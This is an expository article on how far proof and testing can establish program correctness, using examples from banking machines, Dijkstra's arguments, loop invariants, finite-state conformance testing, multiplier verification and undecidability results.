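# Proof and observation as grounds for trusting systems that cannot be fully specified

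## What it means for a program to be correct

In computer science, a program is correct when its behaviour agrees with a specification, which is a statement of what a system must and must not do. A specification may be a sentence in a contract or a page of formulas, and it is formal when it is written in a language with exact rules of meaning. There are two broad ways to find out whether a program meets its specification. Proof means reasoning from the program's text to a conclusion about everything the program could ever do. Observation means running the program and watching what it does, which includes testing before release and monitoring in use. Both methods become harder to apply when the system constantly interacts with an outside world that nobody fully controls, and when nobody can write down in advance everything the system ought to do, as with banking networks, cars in traffic and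 AI agents working on the internet.

### Specification, proof and test

A program is correct only relative to a specification. Suppose a program calculates the monthly interest on a bank account from the balance and the rate. For a balance of $50 at 0.25% a month, the interest is 12.5 cents, and the program prints 13. That output is correct if the specification requires half cents to be rounded up, and wrong if it requires them to be rounded down. If the specification requires only "the nearest cent", both 12 and 13 are acceptable, and the programmer has chosen between them, perhaps without anyone at the bank knowing there was a choice to make.

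Engineers therefore keep two checks separate. The current standard from the professional association IEEE (2025) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a product conforms to its requirements, from validation, which checks whether it satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. Once a program has passed verification, any remaining complaint is about the specification, so validation becomes a matter of checking whether the specification matches what people want. Comparing the printed 13 with the rounding rule is verification. However carefully that is done, someone still has to ask the bank's lawyers whether the law lets the bank round up, which is validation.

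A proof that a program is correct is a chain of reasoning from the program's text and the rules of its programming language to the conclusion that every possible run meets a formal specification. The proof covers inputs that nobody has tried, but it requires a formal specification because one cannot derive a conclusion that nobody has stated exactly.

Testing can begin with less than a proof requires. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines testing very generally as stimulating a system and observing its response. Somebody or something still has to decide whether the response was right, and whatever decides is called the oracle. The survey treats an oracle as a partial function that takes a record of stimuli and responses and returns true or false, though for some records it returns nothing. A formal specification can serve as an oracle,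 as can an earlier version of the program or the rule that software should not crash. If none of these is available, a person reads the output and judges it. The survey counted 694 publications on oracles and related matters between 1978 and 2012. The largest group, 317 of them, dealt with oracles based on a formal specification, and only 56 dealt with what to do when no automatic oracle exists. According to the same survey, most testers in industry have no formal specification to work from.

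### Programs that do not stop

The interest program is what Harel (1987), in *Statecharts*, calls a transformational system, one that turns an input into an output. Specifying such a system usually takes only a relation between the two, which could in principle be a long table listing the acceptable outputs for each input. *On the Development of Reactive Systems* (Harel and Pnueli, 1985) singles out reactive systems as particularly hard to describe. These keep interacting with their environment instead of computing one result and stopping. Harel's examples are telephones, cars, communication networks, operating systems and avionics. A table doesn't work for these systems because the right response to a button depends on what has happened since the system started, and there is no final output. The specifier has to say which whole sequences of inputs, outputs and actions are allowed.

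From December 1982, Harel spent a day a week advising the avionics engineers of the Lavi, a fighter aircraft then under development in Israel. In *Statecharts in the Making*, he recalls asking them what happened when the pilot pressed a certain button on the stick. They would open one volume of a specification of nearly 2,000 pages and read him the clause. When he asked whether that was still true with an infrared missile locked on a ground target, they would say no and point to a different clause in the other volume. By the fifth or sixth question the engineers were often telephoning the air force, and by the eighth or ninth the air force often had no answer either. Yet the same engineers could give the exact algorithm the radar used to measure the distance to a target. Harel points out that the person who finally decided what the button did might well be a programmer working on some remote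 procedure, unaware that she was deciding anything important.

A reactive system can still have a predictable environment. A controller on a circuit board may never stop interacting, but if it exchanges signals only with other chips from the same design team, the team can list nearly everything those chips may do. An open system is a reactive system whose environment its designers neither control nor fully describe. The difference is one of degree, since even the circuit board can overheat, but some systems are clearly open, such as a network of cash machines.

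### One account, several cash machines

MIT's *Reading 14* (2026), from a course on software construction, describes a bank account that several cash machines serve at once. The machines send messages to the bank, which handles them one at a time. To prevent overdrafts, a machine asks for the balance before paying out a dollar. If the balance is at least one dollar, the machine sends a second message to withdraw the dollar. Suppose the account holds exactly one dollar, and two people who share it walk up to machines A and B.

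| Step | Message that reaches the bank | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | $1 |
| 1 | A asks for the balance; the reply is $1 | $1 |
| 2 | B asks for the balance; the reply is $1 | $1 |
| 3 | A withdraws a dollar | $0 |
| 4 | B withdraws a dollar | −$1 |

Each machine has checked the balance, but the account is overdrawn. The table shows the beginning of one run (also called a trace or an execution), which is a sequence of events or states that the system goes through, possibly without end. The messages can reach the bank in six different orders. In two of them, one machine finishes before the other checks the balance, so the second check shows an empty account and the second machine pays out nothing. In the other four, the account ends at minus one dollar. The six orders need not be equally likely. An overdraft requires both checks to arrive in the short gap before either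 withdrawal, which may hardly ever happen on a quiet day.

The order of the messages depends on network traffic, other programs and how the operating system schedules them, and MIT notes that the programmer has little or no control over any of this. The program can therefore run differently on two days even if the same customers press the same buttons. If a programmer slows one machine down to inspect it, the fault may disappear because the delay has changed the order of the messages. The fix is to replace the separate balance check and withdrawal with a single operation that withdraws only if there is enough money in the account.

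Suppose the bank asks three things of this system:

1. The balance never falls below zero.
2. The system eventually answers every request.
3. The system handles suspicious withdrawals sensibly.

### Safety and liveness

The requirements about the balance and about answering differ in a way that matters to anyone watching the system, and computer scientists have defined the difference exactly. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property is the set of acceptable runs, and a program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, use the same idea and discuss specifications that consist of a list of such properties.

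A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. What makes it a safety property is that the bad thing, once it has happened, is beyond repair. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i states and σᵢβ for those states followed by some infinite continuation β. Then P is a safety property if

for every run σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.

The requirement that the balance never fall below zero is a safety property. Once the account in the table reaches minus one dollar, the run has violated the requirement, and no later deposit can change that. Any violation of a safety property shows up in this way after finitely many steps.

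A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. Here no finite beginning is ever beyond repair:

for every finite sequence of states α, there is an infinite β such that αβ is in P.

The answering requirement is of this kind. If a customer asks for money at noon and is still waiting at midnight, the run so far has not violated the requirement, because the machine could still answer. Only an infinite run in which the answer never comes would violate it. In practice, people want their money within, say, thirty seconds. Adding that deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, since thirty seconds without an answer is a bad thing that happens at a definite moment.

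A specification normally needs both kinds of requirement. Manna and Pnueli give the example of programs that must take turns with a shared resource. If the specification only forbids two of them to use it at once, an implementation that never lets any of them in is correct. Similarly, cash machines that stay switched off keep the balance above zero. The answering requirement rules this out, but a bank that promptly refuses every withdrawal still meets both requirements, because a refusal is an answer. The specification must also require the machine to pay out when the money is there.

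Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the argument can be given without it. For any property P, let S contain every run whose finite beginnings can all be continued to runs in P, which makes S a safety property. Let L contain the runs in P and all the runs outside S. P is the intersection of S and L, because every run in P is in both, and a run in S can be in L only if it is in P. L is a liveness property because any finite beginning can be continued to a run in L. If some continuation is in P, it is also in L. If none is, every continuation is outside S and therefore in L. For the interest program, the safety part is that any amount it prints on stopping is the right one, and the liveness part is that it stops.

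The two kinds also call for different proofs. Manna and Pnueli explain that one proves a safety property by showing that some condition holds at the start and that each action of the program preserves it. For the repaired cash machines, the condition is that the balance is zero or more, which is true at the start. A deposit raises the balance, and the new withdrawal operation subtracts a dollar only if the balance is at least a dollar. If those are the only actions, the condition holds in every run, whatever order the messages come in and however many machines the bank installs. The proof fails for the original design because the withdrawal message subtracts a dollar whatever the balance is. It would also fail for the repaired design if the bank later introduced a monthly fee without checking the balance first.

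A proof of a liveness property usually relies on a quantity that measures the distance to the good thing and cannot shrink forever. In this example, the quantity can be the number of requests ahead of the customer's in the queue, which drops each time the bank deals with one, until the customer's turn comes. The proof assumes that the bank's computer keeps working through the queue and that the telephone line delivers the messages. The assumption about the line is an environment assumption, which is a condition on the outside world that a proof takes for granted.

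### What counts as suspicious

Nothing so far helps with suspicious withdrawals. Suppose somebody withdraws $400 at three in the morning in a city where the customer has never used her card. She may be on holiday, or a thief may have the card. The bank's computer receives only a card number, a PIN, an amount, a time and a place, and a thief who knows the PIN can send exactly the messages that the owner would have sent. Nothing in these messages identifies the person using the card, so no set of runs made up of such messages can include every honest withdrawal and exclude every theft.

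The bank can write down a substitute, for instance that the machine refuses any withdrawal above $300 in a country where the customer has not withdrawn money before. This rule is an exact safety property, and a programmer could prove that the software obeys it. Whether the rule is sensible is a question for validation, since it could leave a customer stranded abroad without cash. The bank can use its fraud staff as an oracle for individual cases, but they may disagree with each other and often see a case only after the money has gone. "Sensibly" was presumably also meant to cover next year's frauds, which nobody at the bank can yet describe.

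The bank still has to decide whether to switch the machines on. A proof about the balance can cover every run, provided the machines in the street behave like the ones in the proof. A proof about the answers can assume that the telephone lines recover after a fault, but the bank can only find out whether they do by watching them. For suspicious withdrawals, somebody must first define "suspicious", and will probably have to redefine it once the thieves have adapted. How much of the decision can rest on proof, and how much on a record of observed runs?

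## Dijkstra's case for proof, and when tests can settle the matter

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wanted trust in programs to rest almost entirely on proof. He explained why in a lecture from around 1970, *On the reliability of programs* (EWD303). It contains a version of his most famous remark, that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". People usually quote the remark alone, but in the lecture it is the conclusion of an argument, and some of the premises are stronger than others.

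### Thirty thousand years of multiplication

Dijkstra starts from the size of programs. A large program has many parts, say N of them. If each part is right with probability p, then the probability P that the whole program is right satisfies

P ≤ pᴺ.

If each of a thousand parts is 99.9% likely to be right, the probability P that the whole is right is at most about 37%. To raise that limit to 90%, each part must be about 99.99% likely to be right.

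The inequality assumes that the parts are right or wrong independently. If a single misunderstanding spoils either all the parts or none of them, P can be as high as p. Dijkstra (1970) wrote more cautiously in *Notes on Structured Programming* that P is "something like" pᴺ. The blogger egdaylight traces the exponent to a pessimistic assumption that any part may interact with any other, but this seems mistaken. Interaction explains why P can fall below pᴺ, since parts that are each right can still fail in combination. Dijkstra needs only the rough conclusion that large programs require parts far more reliable than programmers were used to producing.

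Dijkstra argues that testing a part as a black box cannot provide that much confidence in it. A black box is a mechanism whose inner workings one ignores, so one can only give it inputs and check the outputs. His university had a computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Each factor has 2²⁷ possible values, so there are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion. At 2¹⁴ multiplications a second, trying each of them once would take 2⁴⁰ seconds. Dijkstra rounded this to 30,000 years, though it is nearer 35,000. A year of uninterrupted testing would therefore have covered about one case in 35,000 and could have missed entire classes of critical cases.

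Dijkstra's point still holds, although modern hardware could complete the test in his example. A processor core that performs a billion multiplications a second would take about seven months, and a few thousand cores would take an hour or two. But processors now multiply 64-bit numbers, which makes 2¹²⁸ cases. A billion machines, each trying a billion cases a second, would need about eleven trillion years.

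One objection is that no machine will ever perform more than a tiny fraction of these multiplications, so only that fraction has to be right. Dijkstra answers that programmers think in variables. Someone who writes a × b in a program relies on "the product" without knowing which numbers a and b will stand for, and can do so only if the machine multiplies every pair correctly. This is a good answer for anyone who wants to reason about programs in general, but a weaker one for an owner who only wants to know how often the machine will fail in ordinary use, which a statistical sample can help estimate.

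If every case must be right and nobody can try every case, the remaining option is to study how the system works inside. An engineer who studies the multiplier this way may be able to show that if certain cases come out right, all the others must too. Dijkstra thought that for software this reasoning could eventually reduce the number of necessary test cases to zero. He did not expect it to work on arbitrary programs, so he proposed that programmers write only "intellectually manageable" ones, structured so that someone can prove them correct.

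### A loop and its invariant

Here is a small program of that kind. It multiplies a by b through repeated addition.

```
r := 0
n := b
while n ≠ 0:
    r := r + a
    n := n − 1
```

The variable r holds the sum so far, and n counts the additions still to come. The difficulty for a proof is that the number of repetitions depends on b, so one can't simply follow the program from top to bottom. Dijkstra's tool for this is a theorem about loops, which works like the proof about the bank balance: a relation between the variables that holds before the loop starts, and that every repetition preserves, still holds when the loop ends. Such a relation is a loop invariant. For this program, a suitable invariant is

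r + a·n = a·b.

With a = 7 and b = 3, the run looks like this:

| Additions done | r | n | r + 7·n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 21 |
| 2 | 14 | 1 | 21 |
| 3 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The table is only a test, but the same pattern holds for all values of a and b. At the start, r is 0 and n is b, so r + a·n equals a·b. Each repetition adds a to r and subtracts 1 from n, which leaves the sum unchanged because (r + a) + a·(n − 1) = r + a·n. When the loop ends, n is 0, so the invariant reduces to r = a·b, the required answer.

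That argument shows that any answer the program gives is right, but not that it ever gives one. Proving that the program terminates requires a second argument, about n. Since n starts at b and goes down by one each time, it reaches zero after b repetitions, provided that b is a whole number and not negative. A condition like this, which the inputs must satisfy for the proof to apply, is called a precondition. If b is −3, n runs through −3, −4, −5 and so on, and never reaches zero. The invariant remains true at every step, but the user gets no product. The proof also assumes that the machine adds and subtracts exactly. Dijkstra recommended stating such assumptions about the arithmetic from the start.

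For b = 50 million, the loop makes 50 million additions. A faster program takes only 26 repetitions. It starts with x = a, y = b and z = 0, and repeats these steps until y is zero: if y is odd, subtract 1 from y and add x to z; then halve y and double x. The invariant is now z + x·y = a·b. Subtracting 1 from y reduces x·y by x, but adding x to z keeps the total the same. Halving y while doubling x leaves x·y unchanged. The programmer has to write a new proof, but it is hardly longer than the old one, even though the program is harder to understand by watching it run.

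Proofs take effort. After proving a simple search loop correct, Dijkstra admitted in *Notes on Structured Programming* that the "pomp and length" of the proof infuriated him too. He took the length as a warning to stick to simple constructions. Proofs can take much more work when programs run in parallel. According to *On the reliability of programs*, if M operations affect an invariant and no two can overlap in time, the prover checks M cases. If they can overlap, there are in principle 2ᴹ − 1 combinations to check. For ten operations, overlap raises the number of cases from 10 to 1,023. The repaired cash machines avoid this problem because each withdrawal is a single operation.

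Proof can still be worth the effort. Peter Lucas described a proof that had exposed an error in how a compiler for the language PL/I allocated storage. He was speaking at a 1969 NATO conference on software engineering, in an exchange that Martyn (2020) later copied to a mailing list. The compiler's writers and the product test had both missed the error, and Lucas doubted that random tests would easily have found it. He was convinced that the proof cost less than the discussions he had heard among highly paid people about whether the mechanism covered the general case.

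The programmer Hillel Wayne argues in a newsletter post, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, that a little testing may find a real bug, while a little proof doesn't achieve much. In his example, the prover built into the language Dafny finds a real error in a function that searches a list. But it also reports an error for an empty list, and the programmer has to add hints before the prover accepts that the list cannot be empty at that point. A failed test, by contrast, normally comes with an input on which the program went wrong. This is an argument for using tests as well as proofs, and it does not contradict Dijkstra's claim that testing cannot show the absence of bugs.

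### When a few tests cover every case

Others at the NATO conference expected more from testing than Dijkstra did. In the exchange that Martyn copied, Tony Hoare accepted that exhaustive testing is futile but said that tests can establish the base cases of an inductive proof, from which reasoning extends the result to all data. Alan Perlis thought that a number of well-chosen cases would cover the whole problem, and that the difficulty was finding them. Dijkstra replied with his remark about the presence and absence of bugs.

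The remark is false as a universal statement, and the easiest counterexample is a small multiplier. Two 8-bit factors allow only 65,536 multiplications, which Dijkstra's machine could have performed in four seconds. If all the products are right, the tests prove the multiplier correct, provided that each output depends only on the two factors. If the circuit retains something from earlier operations, and goes wrong only when a multiplication follows a certain division, the tester can try all 65,536 pairs and miss the fault.

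Knowledge of a circuit's construction can also make exhaustive testing feasible where it otherwise isn't. Course material from Indiana University gives the example of an adder for two 2-bit numbers, which has 16 possible inputs but can be checked in two phases with 12 tests. Four tests cover the lowest bits of the two numbers, which determine the lowest bit of the sum and a carry. Eight more cover the carry and the two higher bits, which determine the rest of the sum. The saving grows with the size of the adder. If a 64-bit adder works in the same way, one position at a time, 4 + 63 × 8 = 508 tests cover it, whereas a black-box test would have to cover 2¹²⁸ cases. The tests are conclusive only if nothing except the carry passes from one position to the next, which one can learn from the circuit diagram.

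John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart looked for a general principle behind such cases. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), they proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their theorem requires the criterion for choosing tests, such as "at least one test for each path through the program", to be reliable and valid. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Consistent and complete*, defines these qualities under the names "consistent" and "complete". A criterion is reliable if any two test sets that satisfy it either both succeed or both fail. It is valid if, whenever the program is incorrect, some test set that satisfies the criterion reveals this.

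To prove this, suppose a test set T satisfies such a criterion and succeeds, but the program is wrong. By validity, another test set satisfies the criterion and fails. By reliability, T must then fail too, which contradicts the assumption that it succeeded. So the program is right.

The hard part is showing that a criterion is reliable. Suppose a bank's program should charge a fee on balances of $1,000 or less, but charges it only on balances below $1,000. Tests with $500 and $2,000 cover both paths through the program, and both pass. Tests with $500 and $1,000 also cover both paths, but the $1,000 test fails. The criterion "one test per path" is therefore valid for this program but not reliable. Goodenough and Gerhart likewise found that covering all statements, all conditions or all paths is not usually enough.

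A common response is to divide the inputs into classes that the program should handle alike, and to test one member of each. For the fee, the classes would be balances below, at and above $1,000. But these classes are based on the specification, and the program may not treat every input in a class alike. If a programmer had inserted a special rule for balances of exactly $777, the three tests would still pass.

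Sometimes the assumption does nearly all the work. Suppose an engineer knows that a circuit computes some expression of the form

c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab

but does not know the four constants. Then four tests settle every case of Dijkstra's multiplier. The result for 0 × 0 must be 0, so c₀ is 0. The results for 1 × 0 and 0 × 1 give c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 0, and the result for 1 × 1 gives c₃ = 1. It would be hard to establish that the circuit has this form, though, without an analysis that comes close to a proof that it multiplies.

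### Sealed boxes with a limited number of states

There is also a theorem about such tests for reactive systems, even though their possible input sequences have no maximum length. It applies to finite-state machines, which are always in one of finitely many states. The current state and the next input together determine the output and the next state. Engineers use these machines to describe communication protocols, telephone exchanges and controllers.

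Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use a turnstile as an example. It has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it with no visible response. A push on the bar gets the response "locked" or "free", depending on the state. Suppose the turnstile locks again after each passage and extra coins make no difference. A manufacturer delivers it as a sealed box, and a tester runs three tests, resetting the box before each.

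| Inputs | Required responses | What the test establishes |
|---|---|---|
| push, push | locked, locked | pushing a locked turnstile leaves it locked |
| coin, coin, push | none, none, free | a second coin leaves it unlocked |
| coin, push, push | none, free, locked | it locks again after a passage |

If the box is a finite-state machine with at most two states, these eight inputs prove that it will respond correctly to every sequence of coins and pushes, however long. A push gets the response "locked" at the start and "free" after a coin, so the box must have been in two different states, and by assumption it has no others. The tests completely describe the machine because they show its response to both possible inputs in each state and, through the final push, which state comes next.

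Edward Moore posed the general problem in 1956, according to the survey by Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*. M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow later showed, independently of each other, that a finite set of tests can solve it if the tester knows a limit on the number of states. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe the recipe, known as the W-method. Each test consists of

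1. a sequence that leads to some state of the specification,
2. up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs, and
3. a sequence that helps to tell the states apart.

If a box has at most k more states than the specification and passes every test of this form, it matches the specification on all inputs. For the turnstile, k is 0, the sequences "nothing" and "coin" lead to the two states, and a push distinguishes the states.

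Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, divide the proof into two steps. Suppose the specification has n states that all behave differently. The tests first show that the sequences leading to those states also lead to n different states of the box. At most k states of the box are then left to find. While any are missing, at least one is a single input away from a state already found, so k further inputs are enough to reach them all. The tester can use the one remaining input to try every input in every state. The distinguishing sequences then show that the box has moved to a state that matches the specification. Any longer run consists of moves the tests have already covered, so it cannot reveal anything new.

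The tester needs several assumptions besides the limit on states. Lee and Yannakakis require that the box does not change during the tests and accepts the same inputs as the specification, and the W-method also needs a working reset. Under these conditions, and with no extra states, the total length of the tests grows in proportion to d·n³, where d is the number of different inputs. Vasilevskii showed that some machines cannot be checked with substantially shorter tests. This length can be quite manageable. For example, Vaandrager and Melse mention a model of the server side of TCP, an internet protocol, in the FreeBSD operating system, with 55 states and 13 inputs, which makes d·n³ about two million.

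The number of tests grows quickly with the number of extra states the tester allows for. Imagine a turnstile that locks again when someone inserts a third coin in a row. It needs three states to distinguish one coin from two, yet it passes all three tests in the table. If the tester allows for one extra state, the W-method yields six tests, and one of them, coin, coin, coin, push, exposes the fault. Two extra states require twelve tests, and each further state doubles the number. With twenty extra states, a turnstile with two inputs needs about three million tests. In general, *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives a limit proportional to n²·dᵏ⁺¹.

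Moore had already explained, using the example of a combination lock, why no cleverer method could avoid this growth. Suppose the specification describes a keypad with ten digits that never opens the door, but the manufacturer has secretly built in a six-digit code, say 402817. The hidden mechanism needs only six states, because it just has to store how many digits of the code have been entered correctly so far. Unless the tester enters 402817, the box responds exactly as it would without a code, so the tester has to try all million combinations. Each additional digit requires one more state and multiplies the tester's work by ten. Yannakakis, in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, gives the general rule that k extra states multiply the work by dᵏ, where d is the number of possible inputs.

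If there is no limit on the number of states, no finite set of tests is enough. Vaandrager and Melse explain that if the longest test has N inputs, the box may work perfectly for N inputs and fail on the next. They also doubt that a small limit is realistic, because each extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. One such variable in the TCP server could add 55 states. With 13 inputs, this would multiply the number of tests by 13⁵⁵, or about 10⁶¹.

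Vaandrager and Melse therefore propose a different assumption, which limits how far away the extra states are instead of how many there are. Every state of the box must be within k inputs of a state that the tester reaches by one of the known sequences. For the TCP server and k = 2, this allows boxes with up to 9,309 states, whereas the old assumption allowed up to 57. They proved that the W-method and several related methods detect every fault in this much larger class without additional tests.

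Some methods that use fewer tests lack this advantage. One of them checks the turnstile with five tests and detects every faulty box with up to three states, but it misses a five-state box in which every extra state is only one input away. The W-method exposes that fault because its six tests include the sequence coin, push, coin, push.

The new assumption is more plausible for accidental faults than for deliberate ones. A careless programmer probably leaves most mistakes within a few steps of normal operation, while someone who hides a code can make it as long as they like.

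Testers can reduce the number of tests further by assuming more. Kruger and colleagues discuss a coffee machine whose four inputs are coffee, espresso, tea and a one-euro coin. For a simple hypothesis about how the machine works, and two extra states, the W-method produces 112 tests. If the tester assumes that the espresso and tea buttons are not needed to reach any new state, 12 tests remain. But the tester cannot confirm that assumption from outside the machine, and in the example the real machine does sell espresso, for two euros.

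Open systems also often break the assumptions because the same inputs can lead to different runs, depending on the order in which messages arrive, as with the cash machines. Yannakakis points out that if the system makes such choices at random and has a reliable reset, repeating the tests will reveal any fault with a probability that approaches one. This statistical confidence is weaker than the certainty the turnstile's tests provide.

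All the conclusive tests in these examples depend on an assumption about structure: the absence of memory, a carry as the only connection, or a limit on the number of states. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot confirm such an assumption by testing, because a sufficiently complicated box that violates it could pass the same tests. So Dijkstra was right about a true black box, unless someone can guarantee that it has few inputs and no memory. He was too pessimistic about tests combined with knowledge of the design.

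### How engineers verify multipliers today

Engineers long ago stopped relying on sample tests alone for multipliers. *Formal Verification of an Iterative Low-Power x86 Floating-Point Multiplier with Redundant Feedback* (2011) cites earlier proofs for Intel's Pentium 4 and AMD's K7 processors. *Modeling Algorithms in SystemC and ACL2* (2014) reports that AMD built a library of more than 600 lemmas over fifteen years for proofs about its floating-point circuits.

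A recent method for integer multipliers turns the circuit into algebra. Kaufmann and Saccomani (2026), in *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification*, start from a circuit made of AND gates and negations. If bits are the numbers 0 and 1, "x and y" is the product xy, and "not x" is 1 − x. The specification becomes the requirement that

S − A·B = 0,

where A and B are the numbers that the input bits represent and S is the number that the output bits represent. Starting from the outputs, a program replaces each bit with the expression for the gate that produces it, and works backwards until only input bits remain. If everything cancels, the circuit multiplies correctly in all 2¹²⁸ cases.

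For some designs, the intermediate expressions become enormous before they cancel. The usual cause is a fast adder in the final stage, which calculates carries in advance instead of passing them along one position at a time. One tool, AMulet2, replaces this adder with a simple one and uses a SAT solver to check that the two are equivalent. A SAT solver either finds values that make a logical formula true or shows that there are none. Here the formula is true when the two adders give different outputs for the same input, so if no values satisfy it, the adders are equivalent.

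Previously, separate programs checked the algebra and the SAT solver's work, and both could accept their parts even if the two parts concerned different circuits. Kaufmann and Saccomani combined the two parts into one theorem in Lean, a proof assistant with a small kernel that checks proofs, and Lean itself reads the circuit file. They obtained such a theorem for each of the 192 designs in a collection of 64-bit multipliers, and Lean checked each one in under seven minutes. One still has to trust the kernel, the statement of the theorem and, because the final calculation is too large for the kernel, the Lean compiler.

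The other tool in their study, TalisMan2, also uses sampled inputs. It runs small pieces of the circuit on them and looks for simple relations between the bits. For instance, it may find that three input bits x, y and z always add up to 2c + u, where c is the carry and u is the remaining bit of the sum. For some designs it guesses more than 40,000 such relations. It uses a relation in the proof only after the SAT solver has shown that it has no exceptions.

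## What cannot be proved about algorithms

A proof can cover all 2¹²⁸ cases of a multiplier, but no method can prove every truth about every program. There are three reasons, which are easy to confuse. Some questions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers them correctly for every program. Incompleteness means that a given set of axioms leaves some true statements about programs without a proof. Other questions have an algorithm, but it would take far too long to run. Someone checking a particular system needs to know which of these limits, if any, applies to it.

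### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. Suppose somebody had written such a program, called halts. Then one could write another:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p): loop forever
    else: stop
```

When `contrary` is run on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` outputs that it stops, and stops if `halts` outputs that it loops. Either way `halts` is wrong about this program, so it cannot be right about all programs. Symons and Horner (2019) point out in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* that this already rules out a fully general method of verification, since "the program halts" is a valid specification.

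Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost any question about a program's behaviour. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. One such property is calculating the interest according to the bank's rule. The theorem does not cover facts about a program's text or construction. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of having at most 100 states, which one can check by counting.

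The proof turns any checker for such a property into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program calculates the interest correctly, and let G be a program that does. To find out whether some program M halts on an input w, write a program Q that takes a balance and

1. runs M on w and ignores the result, then
2. runs G on the balance.

If M halts on w, Q gives the same answers as G and is correct. If M does not halt, Q never reaches the second step, prints nothing and is not correct. The checker's verdict on Q therefore shows whether M halts on w, which no algorithm can determine in general. The same construction works for a property that a silent program has, such as "never prints a wrong amount". In that case G must be a program that lacks the property, and a verdict that Q lacks it means that M halts on w.

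### What Rice's theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single method for verifying all programs, but it doesn't make any individual program unverifiable. The multiplication loop is written in an ordinary language, and it can be proved correct in a few lines using its invariant. Dijkstra's advice to write only programs that one can prove correct avoids the problem because nobody then has to verify arbitrary programs.

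Restricting the programming language also helps, but some questions remain undecidable. If every loop must have its number of repetitions fixed before it starts, every program halts. One such program takes a number x, runs M on w for x steps, and prints 0 if M has halted by then and 1 otherwise. Deciding whether it prints 0 for some x is equivalent to deciding whether M halts on w, which no algorithm can do for every M and w.

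The halting problem is decidable in principle for finite-state systems. A machine with n states that receives no further input must either stop or repeat a state within n steps, and once it repeats a state it cycles forever. Running it for n steps therefore shows whether it will ever stop. Real computers are finite, but a laptop with eight gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power of 64 billion possible memory states, so this test would take far too long to be practical.

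A verification tool can also return "unknown". Dafny's prover did something similar when it rejected a correct step until the programmer added hints. By Rice's theorem, a tool that always finishes and is never wrong must return "unknown" for infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many, someone could add a table of the right answers to the tool, and it would then decide every program, which the theorem rules out. The programmer can often rewrite a program that the tool cannot handle into one that it can.

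### A program that never halts, without a proof

Incompleteness can affect a single program. Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, such that a computer can check whether a text is a valid proof in T. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, is an example. The following program searches for a contradiction in T:

```
for every text, in order of length:
    if the text is a proof in T that 0 = 1: stop
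```

Suppose a program checks every proof in a formal theory T, one by one, and halts only when it finds a proof of a contradiction. If T is consistent, there is no such proof and the program never halts. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. If T meets these conditions, it can prove that the program never halts if and only if T is consistent. A proof in T that the program never halts would therefore give a proof in T of its own consistency, so a consistent T cannot prove that the program never halts.

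A stronger theory may provide the missing proof. Ordinary set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and therefore that the search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic never ends. If set theory is consistent, it can't prove the same about itself. Anyone who trusts T's proofs presumably already believes that the search for a contradiction in T will never succeed, but they can't derive that belief from T.

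Turing's result shows that every theory has such gaps. Suppose T proved only true statements and could prove, of every program that never halts, that it doesn't. Then one could run any program on one computer while another computer searched through T's proofs. Sooner or later either the program would halt or the search would find a proof that it never does, and that would solve the halting problem. So some never-halting programs have no proof in T, though this argument does not single any of them out. Ordinary programs are unlikely to be among them: the multiplication loop, for example, needs only elementary arithmetic and induction. (Peter Wegner's claim that interactive systems are incomplete rests on a separate argument, about systems whose input never ends.)

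### The explosion of states

Model checking is an automatic method of proof for finite-state systems. A model checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible step, and looks for a run that violates the specification. Suppose ten people who share the account with one dollar in it go to ten of the original, faulty cash machines. If each machine sends two messages, these can arrive in about 2.4 quadrillion different orders. The model checker doesn't have to examine each order separately, because many lead to the same state. Each machine either has not yet checked the balance, has found a dollar there, has paid out or has refused, so there are at most 4¹⁰ states, or about a million. But each additional machine multiplies this limit by four, and for thirty machines it is about 10¹⁸. This growth is called state explosion.

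A tool can often avoid listing all the states. The cash machines are interchangeable, so it only needs to record how many are in each of the four conditions. For thirty machines, this leaves 5,456 combinations. Some model checkers also describe huge sets of states with a single formula. According to Symons and Horner, model checkers have verified hardware circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states. By comparison, they count about 10³⁰ paths in a 1,000-line program with a two-way branch every ten lines, already too many to test one by one. A large number of cases therefore doesn't by itself show that a proof is infeasible.

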